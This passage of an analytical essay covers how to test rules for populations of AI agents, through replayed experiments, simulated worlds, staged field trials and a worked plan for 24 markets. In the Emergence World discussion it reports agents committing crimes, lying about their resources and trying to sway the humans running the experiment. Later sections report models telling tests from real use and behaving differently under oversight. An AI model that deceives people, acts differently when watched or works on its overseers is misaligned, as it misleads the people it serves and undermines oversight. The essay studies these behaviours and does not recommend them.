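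The frozen samples made it possible to test whether luck was the whole explanation. If it was, populations restarted from early and late samples should evolve the ability to use citrate equally often. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that it evolved again more readily from later samples, which suggests that something earlier in the population's history had made it more likely. Turner, Blount and Lenski used the same method in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (2015) to study a later extinction in that flask. Bacteria that could not use citrate had lived beside those that could for more than 10,000 generations, and then died out. This extinction should recur in most replays if the state of the population had made it inevitable, but only rarely if a laboratory accident had caused it.

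Replays show which outcomes are likely from a given starting point, but only under the conditions that the researchers repeat. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) disputes the usual reading of the long wait for citrate use. Earlier experiments by the same group had produced citrate users much sooner by selecting for them directly. Both results can be right, because the change may be rare in Lenski's flasks and common under other conditions. Similarly, a collapse that never occurs in a simulated market could still be common in a market with different rules.

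Operators of agent populations could copy Lenski's habit of saving samples before anyone knows which will matter. If they backed up every agent's memory each week, researchers could go back after a failure and look for the week in which it became likely. Without those backups, researchers would have to start from the beginning, and the new run might never reach the same situation.

### Worlds with and without emissions

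The Earth has no control group either, and climate scientists build one by simulation. To estimate how much human emissions contributed to a heatwave, they simulate the climate many times with those emissions and many times without. If P1 is the chance of such a heatwave with emissions and P0 is the chance without them, then:

share of the risk due to emissions = 1 − P0 / P1

In 2004 Peter Stott and colleagues used this approach to study the European heatwave of 2003. They judged it very likely that human influence had at least doubled the risk of such a hot summer, and so accounted for at least half of that risk. This result is about the risk of similar heatwaves, and does not establish that the 2003 heatwave would never have happened without emissions.

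The same calculation would work for agent societies. Suppose researchers run 100 worlds in which agents can see each other's prices and 100 in which they cannot, and trading collapses in 20 of the first and 5 of the second. The share of the risk due to visible prices is 1 − 0.05 / 0.20, or 75 per cent. With 20 worlds of each kind and 4 collapses against 1, the share would again be 75 per cent, but the evidence would be much weaker. Even if visible prices made no difference, at least four of the five collapses would occur in the worlds with visible prices about 17 per cent of the time.

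Climate simulations have a large advantage over simulated societies because they are based on physical laws that scientists have tested independently, and researchers can compare them with long records of past weather. Nobody knows equivalent laws for AI agents, and records of them cover a few years at most, so both P0 and P1 could be badly wrong even with thousands of simulated worlds.

### How many worlds are enough?

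The calculation for switching a rule on and off in random weeks also applies to worlds. Researchers with twelve worlds could choose which six get the rule in 924 ways, so the smallest one-sided p-value (which counts only results in the rule's favour) is 1 in 924, or about 0.1 per cent.

| Worlds, half of them treated | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2, or 50% |
| 4 | 1/6, or 17% |
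| 6 | 1/20, or 5% |
| 8 | 1/70, or 1.4% |
| 12 | 1/924, or 0.1% |

Only the number of worlds counts here, just as extra agents did not help the comparison of two trading platforms.

Rare disasters require many more worlds. If each world has a chance p of collapsing, the chance that none of n worlds collapses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate of collapse that is still compatible with seeing none, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

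p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 worlds this limit is about 14 per cent. A regulator who saw 20 simulated markets survive therefore could not rule out a true collapse rate of one in seven or eight. The limit is 45 per cent with five worlds and 3 per cent with 100, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300.

These figures account only for chance differences between worlds. If agents cannot leave the marketplace in any of the simulated worlds, but real agents can, running 300 worlds repeats the same mistake 300 times. Researchers who can run only a few worlds could vary such assumptions from one world to another, though they would then need more worlds to tell which assumption made a difference.

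### Five towns of AI agents

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the start-up Emergence AI, is the best-known comparison of whole AI worlds. It describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. The towns had more than 40 places to visit, and the agents had over 120 tools. They could vote on new rules and keep diaries. They could also steal, punch each other and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbade theft, violence and arson. An agent that ran out of energy died.

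Four of the towns each used a single model and the fifth used a mixture. The agents' roles, the rules and the starting conditions were the same everywhere. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own report, gives these results:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
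| All four models | 352 | 3 |

The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but neglected to do what they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. Fortune (2026) called the Claude town a largely stable democratic society with zero crime, but the crime count excludes lying. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the town's accounts and confirmed 18 cases of agents misrepresenting their resources in the Claude town, more than in any other town. These agents typically claimed to be poor while they still had credits.

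The table has one town for each model, so on its own it cannot show whether the towns differ because of the model or by chance. Emergence AI says it ran each version "several times" and that the numbers varied but the broad outcome stayed the same. Neither the company's report nor the paper gives the number of runs, and both present figures from one representative run of each town. The logs Akkil and colleagues released are also from those runs.

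If the reruns were as consistent as the company says, chance is a poor explanation for the biggest differences. Suppose "several" means three, and every agent survived in every Claude and Gemini run and none survived in any Grok or GPT-5-mini run. If the model made no difference to survival, twelve runs would split this neatly by model only about once in 154 times. But outsiders cannot check this consistency, and someone at the company had to judge which run was representative. Emergence AI may already have enough runs for a reasonable test, and publishing the number of survivors and crimes in each run would take little work.

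In their list of limitations, Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank and offer their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. Elsewhere they go further and argue that a high crime count under identical rules shows that a tendency to coercion comes from the model. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. But the Grok town reached 183 crimes in about four days, which does not suggest that agents need weeks to turn to crime.

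Akkil and colleagues' conclusions about the mixed town are less secure. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town but three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one. The researchers take this as a sign that agents can pick up bad habits from their neighbours, but one of the two Claude agents committed all three crimes. Agents on the same model also varied widely. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the paper's count, while a third committed three. A rerun in which one agent met different neighbours on the first day might have gone quite differently.

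Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain one another. A simpler explanation, given in the company's own report, is that crime stopped rising when seven of the ten agents died. The total number of crimes is 237 in the paper and 352 in the company's report, with no explanation in either for the difference.

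The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the choice of model can change what happens to a small town of agents, but much weaker evidence for any particular number. Even if the results replicated perfectly, they would apply only to these versions of the models, which Akkil and colleagues chose partly because they were cheap to run, and to ten agents with these roles and instructions.

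### Would real agents do the same?

A simulation can be repeated perfectly and still be wrong about the world outside it. In a 2025 review, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg argued that many studies that simulate societies with language models check only whether the behaviour looks believable. Believability is a weak test for models that have learned to imitate human writing.

The objection is strongest when language models stand in for people. It is weaker for a simulated society of AI agents, because the models themselves are the subject of the study and researchers can use the same models, instructions and memory systems that real owners use. Only the surroundings are artificial. But real surroundings include owners who interfere, customers who complain and money that someone could lose, and any of these could keep real agents honest or drive them to cheat.

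A better check is to test the simulation against a result that its makers did not use to build it. A simulated Moltbook, for example, should show upvotes growing more slowly than comments, as they did on the real site, even if nobody adjusted it to do so. Matching one pattern is not enough, since different processes can produce the same pattern. It would be more convincing if researchers published a forecast of the effect of a change to the real site, such as making agents solve a puzzle before posting, and the forecast proved correct. A simulation that passed several such tests would deserve some trust for similar changes, though not necessarily for a much larger population.

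Agents may also notice that their world is artificial. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues reported that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Newer models may well be better at it. Emergence AI says that some of its agents recognised that other simulated worlds existed and tried to interact with them, and that one agent, Mira, began testing whether its posts on the town's billboard could influence the humans running the experiment. These are the company's interpretations, but they are a reason not to assume that agents believe a simulated town is real.

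Whether agents recognise a test matters only if recognising it changes what they do. It may well, since telling sellers about oversight changed how readily they colluded in Agrawal and colleagues' double auctions.

Suppose agents cheat in 10 per cent of real deals, and a new rule would reduce this to 6 per cent. In a simulation, they recognise half of the deals as tests and never cheat in those. The simulated cheating rate will be 5 per cent without the rule and 3 per cent with it, a drop of 2 points instead of 4. The proportional reduction is still 40 per cent, so a simulation with this problem can estimate ratios such as P0/P1 more accurately than the rates themselves.

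The ratio is also wrong if the rule makes the simulation look more artificial. Suppose the rule is useless, but its odd wording leads agents to recognise 80 per cent of deals as tests instead of 50 per cent. Cheating in the simulation will fall from 5 to 2 per cent, and the rule will appear to prevent 60 per cent of cheating.

Researchers could partly measure how recognising a simulation affects agents' behaviour by telling the agents in a random half of the worlds that they are in one and leaving the others to work it out. If the agents who were told behave much better, recognition affects behaviour, and the results from the other worlds need caution. If the two halves behave alike, either recognition makes little difference or nearly all the agents had already guessed. To find out which, researchers would need to compare the simulated deals with real ones, for example by replaying recorded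 deals with the same messages and prices up to the moment when the agent must decide.

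## How can a trial be run when the trial itself may do harm?

Closed simulations can't answer every question about a new rule or a new kind of agent, so sooner or later someone has to try it in a market where people can lose money. If they wait, they will know better what to look for, but by then many people will depend on the agents, and a bad result may come too late to act on.

### Collingridge's dilemma

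David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a technology attracts people with an interest in keeping it, and they obstruct later controls.

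Collingridge advised staying able to correct mistakes by preferring decisions whose errors show up quickly and cost little to fix, keeping several options open, and relying on many small units instead of a few large ones. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that this ability costs money, and that people who cannot predict a technology's harms cannot know how much to spend on it, since the mistakes might turn out to be trivial.

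Croy's own answer was that foresight comes in degrees. People in 1990 could not predict everything that electric cars would lead to, but they could predict far more than people in 1908 could about cars. Foresight about AI agents also seems to come in degrees, and a series of small trials can add to it while change is still fairly easy. However, results from small populations may not hold for large ones, as the naming game showed.

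### Letting the world in by steps

Agents in a sealed simulation cannot browse the internet, spend real money or write to strangers. This keeps the simulation safe, but it may not show what the agents would do if they could. Giving them these abilities makes the results more believable but also lets the agents do damage. The conflict is milder where agents deal mostly with one another, because the outside world then affects the outcome less. It never fully disappears in a market meant to serve people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) say in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since its agents must eventually exchange something with human customers and businesses.

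The usual compromise is staged release. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends simple simulations, then realistic tests in isolation, then a small real-world pilot with extra supervision, and finally full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage conflict with those of the previous stage, researchers should find out why before continuing.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that each stage gives up a different assumption and brings a different danger. A simulation depends on a model of the world that may be wrong. A supervised field trial uses the real world, but it can hurt people and expose private information. Relaxing one restriction at a time is therefore sensible, because it lets researchers tell which change caused any trouble.

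Each step needs written conditions for going further and for stopping. The mosquito trial in Yogyakarta had a simple stopping condition that anyone with the figures could check. According to *Aedes aegypti abundance and insecticide resistance profiles*, the team stopped releasing mosquitoes in an area once more than 60 per cent of those caught there carried *Wolbachia* in each of three consecutive release weeks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) asks for stopping conditions set in advance when AI systems control laboratory equipment or robots, and argues that the burden of proof should rise faster than the range of things a system can do.

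*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for clear criteria for updating and withdrawing agents. Approval of one version should not automatically cover the next, even if only the agent's instructions have changed.

Stopping a trial may not undo its effects. Biologists have the same worry about gene drives, engineered genes that pass to nearly all of an animal's offspring and so spread through a wild population. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* notes that some of these genes would keep spreading after researchers stopped releasing the mosquitoes. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024) describes one precaution, which is to test the parts separately first, in a form that cannot spread. Researchers could do something similar with AI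 agents by wiping their memories every week, so that bad habits are less likely to outlast the trial. Such a trial would reveal nothing about habits that take longer than a week to form.

### Keeping some places free of agents

Staged release can show that a step is dangerous, but not how prices or jobs would have developed without agents. Finding that out requires some regions or services to stay free of agents. Someone would have to choose these before agents spread, preferably at random. Otherwise the agent-free regions will be the ones where few people wanted agents.

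A trial may harm the people it leaves untreated for comparison. Of the 318 dengue cases that Utarini and colleagues found in the untreated areas of Yogyakarta, 102 led to a hospital stay. The released mosquitoes would have prevented about 245 of these cases if they had protected the untreated areas as well as they protected the others. *Impact of Wolbachia-mediated incompatible and sterile insect techniques on dengue incidence* reports that 331,192 people in Singapore lived in the areas without releases. Both trials kept up the usual mosquito control everywhere. *Impact of randomised wmel Wolbachia deployments on notified dengue cases* reports that the Yogyakarta team released its mosquitoes in the untreated areas six months after the trial ended, which was fair to the residents but ended the comparison.

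In a trial of AI agents, nobody knows beforehand whether people in the regions that get the agents will be better or worse off than people in the regions that don't. That uncertainty is the best argument for choosing the regions by lot, but the argument weakens as results come in.

Competition would make agent-free regions hard to maintain. Suppose one region bars its shops from using agents, while shops across the border use agents to buy stock more cheaply and cut prices by 5 per cent. The region's shops start to lose customers, a few ask for exemptions, and each exemption makes the next one harder to refuse. Tomašev and colleagues observe that the separation between an agent economy and the human one depends on everybody's choices, so no single actor controls it. Residents could also use agents on their own phones. A shop could demand proof that a real person holds each account, but that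 person could still hand the account to an agent.

Biologists can at least use distance to separate a trial from its comparison areas. In an example from Connolly and colleagues, a gene drive spreads 20 kilometres a year during a two-year trial, with a 35-kilometre buffer between the release zone and the comparison areas. Even that buffer would be barely wide enough, or slightly too narrow. For software, the barriers would have to be legal or technical. The services easiest to close to agents are probably those that already deal with people face to face, and they may be too unlike other services to make a good comparison.

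### A plan for 24 markets

In an invented example, agents buy and sell for their owners in 24 separate online markets. A regulator is considering a rule that every agent must disclose its past dealings before it bargains. The rule might deter cheats, but it might also shut out honest newcomers, who have no past dealings to disclose. The regulator and the markets agree on a plan for a trial and publish it before the trial starts.

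Researchers first run 200 sealed copies of a market with the rule, and trading collapses in two of them, or 1 per cent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger the less anyone trusts the simulation. With a factor of 5, the planners should allow for a 5 per cent chance of collapse in each real market. If twelve markets adopted the rule at once, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would collapse is:

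1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent

With two markets it is about 10 per cent. The factor of 5 is a guess, but the calculation is a good reason to begin with two.

Next, 200 volunteers let their agents trade under the rule with £20 each, so together they can lose at most £4,000. If that goes well, a public draw puts the 24 markets in random order, and the rule takes effect in stages in that order.

| Months | Markets with the rule | Condition for the next step |
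|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | None | Complete records from all 24 markets |
| 4–5 | The first 2 | Auditors find at least 95% of disclosures accurate, and no halt remains unexplained |
| 6–7 | The first 6 | The same |
| 8–12 | The first 12 | A decision about all 24 |

If a condition is not met, the next markets wait, but their order stays the same, because organisers who could skip a troublesome market would soon spoil the comparison.

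The main outcome is the number of complaints of cheating that dispute staff uphold per 1,000 deals. The staff judge each complaint without seeing which market it came from. For each market, the organisers subtract the rate in months 1–3 from the rate in months 10–12. They then compare the average change in the first twelve markets with the average change in the last twelve. Suppose the changes within each group have a standard deviation of 4. The margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

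2.07 × 4 × √(1/12 + 1/12) ≈ 3.4

Disclosure costs the agents' owners time and money, so the regulator decides beforehand that the rule must prevent at least 2 complaints per 1,000 deals to be worth having. Three possible results would lead to different decisions:

| Estimated fall in complaints | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.6 to 9.4 | Extend the rule to the other twelve markets |
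| 4 | 0.6 to 7.4 | Change nothing, and measure for six more months |
| −2 (a rise) | −5.4 to 1.4 | Withdraw the rule |

Extending the trial, as in the second row, gives it another opportunity to succeed by chance, so the plan sets a stricter standard of proof for the extension. Connolly and colleagues say a stricter standard may also be necessary when researchers add new sites to a trial after an early look at the results. A second outcome is newcomers' share of deals. If it falls by more than a quarter compared with the markets without the rule, the regulator will not adopt the rule, however many complaints it prevents.

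The stopping rule counts complaints when customers file them, because a ruling could take weeks. Each market has a warning level that it would pass by chance in about 2 per cent of weeks. The first twelve markets will spend about 330 market-weeks under the rule, so halting a market the first time it passed this level would cause six or seven false alarms. The plan therefore halts a market only after two weeks in a row above the level. There are about 318 pairs of consecutive weeks, so the expected number of false alarms is 318 × 0.02² ≈ 0.13, or roughly one in every eight trials. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because a bad week is often followed by another. Waiting for a second week also prolongs any real harm. If two markets halt in the same month, the whole trial stops.

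No formula will cover everything, so the plan also lets Ingrid Dahl, a retired bank supervisor with no stake in any of the markets, suspend the rule or freeze trading at any hour without asking anyone. Only an independent board can restart the trial. Some failures would happen too fast for her to stop, so all 24 markets would also use the automatic overseers that Tomašev and colleagues propose, which freeze a suspicious account or transaction until a person can look at it.

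Extra supervision can make a trial's results misleading, because human staff may quietly fix problems that would appear once they left. All 24 markets therefore get the same extra staff, who leave before month 10. The last three months are riskier without them, but closer to how the markets would normally run.

### What the plan would miss

The plan's comparison between markets could not detect slow drift that affects all of them. If new models made agents everywhere a little more willing to cheat, complaints would rise equally in markets with and without the rule, so the difference between them would stay the same. The organisers could see the rise in the raw figures but could not tell what had caused it. They would also miss effects of the rule that take more than a year to develop. For example, owners might eventually start selling agents with clean records to cheats, which would make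 the disclosures worthless.

Cheats could also move from the first twelve markets into the last twelve. As with the shopping agents that learned to ask first for discounts, the comparison would then show a benefit even if the rule had prevented no cheating. The organisers should track owners who change markets and report the total number of complaints across all 24.

A harm that appears only when the markets are joined would be even harder to find. With separate markets, an agent that gets an unfair mark on its record loses business in one place. In a single joined market, every possible partner could refuse it. The organisers could join the markets gradually, but their evidence would weaken as they got closer to a single market. Joining them in pairs would leave twelve units to compare, groups of four would leave six, and a single market would leave no comparison. The twelve treated markets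 are also too few to rule out a rare disaster. Even if none collapsed, the true rate of collapse could be as high as 22 per cent.

### Who holds the records

Each market has records of its own deals and complaints. Developers know when they changed a model, and the agents' owners know what instructions they gave. Tomašev and colleagues warn that perhaps nobody will be able to see the state of the whole system. An outside researcher would see even less. Researchers studying Moltbook, for example, had to guess from public posts which agents people were controlling.

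Market operators and developers could run this trial most easily, but both have money at stake. An operator might prefer a rule that brings in more deals to one that prevents more cheating. A university team has less reason to favour a result, but it can lose access as soon as its findings become embarrassing. A regulator that can legally demand records seems the best sponsor, provided that independent analysts do the calculations and the markets cannot veto publication. The markets would have to start saving records before month 1, because nobody can reconstruct a baseline from deleted logs.

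Disclosure also creates a privacy problem, because an agent's history includes the people it dealt with. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An agent could prove that it had completed 50 deals with no more than one upheld complaint, without naming any of its partners. The auditors would still need to check that the records behind the proof were accurate.

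### Who has to agree

In Yogyakarta, the leaders of 37 urban villages agreed to the mosquito releases on behalf of their communities, while each patient who gave blood, or a guardian, signed a consent form. Most residents of the treated areas probably did not know that mosquitoes had been released there, according to Utarini and colleagues. Individual refusals could not have been honored, because the mosquitoes could not be kept away from the houses of people who refused.

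Testing a market rule raises the same difficulty. The organisers can ask the agents' owners to agree when they open an account, and let those who object leave without penalty. But a plumber who accepts a job from an agent may never have heard of the trial. The markets could warn such people clearly, compensate them for losses, and give customers' representatives a say in the plan. These measures do not amount to individual consent, and going without it is easier to defend for a disclosure rule that the organisers can withdraw in a day than for a change that might spread and persist.

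People disagree about whether the agents' own welfare should count. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that developers should start assessing their systems for this and preparing for it. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, responded to such arguments in 2025 by saying that there is no evidence that current systems are conscious, and that research on their welfare is premature and dangerous because it encourages people to believe they are.

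No accepted test can settle whether the agents can be harmed. The answer would hardly affect a rule about disclosure, but it might affect the sealed runs, since researchers have already built worlds in which agents starve, rob one another and die. Anyone who takes Long and Sebo's possibility seriously has a reason to run no more of these than the study needs. Suleyman's side could accept the same limit to save on computing.
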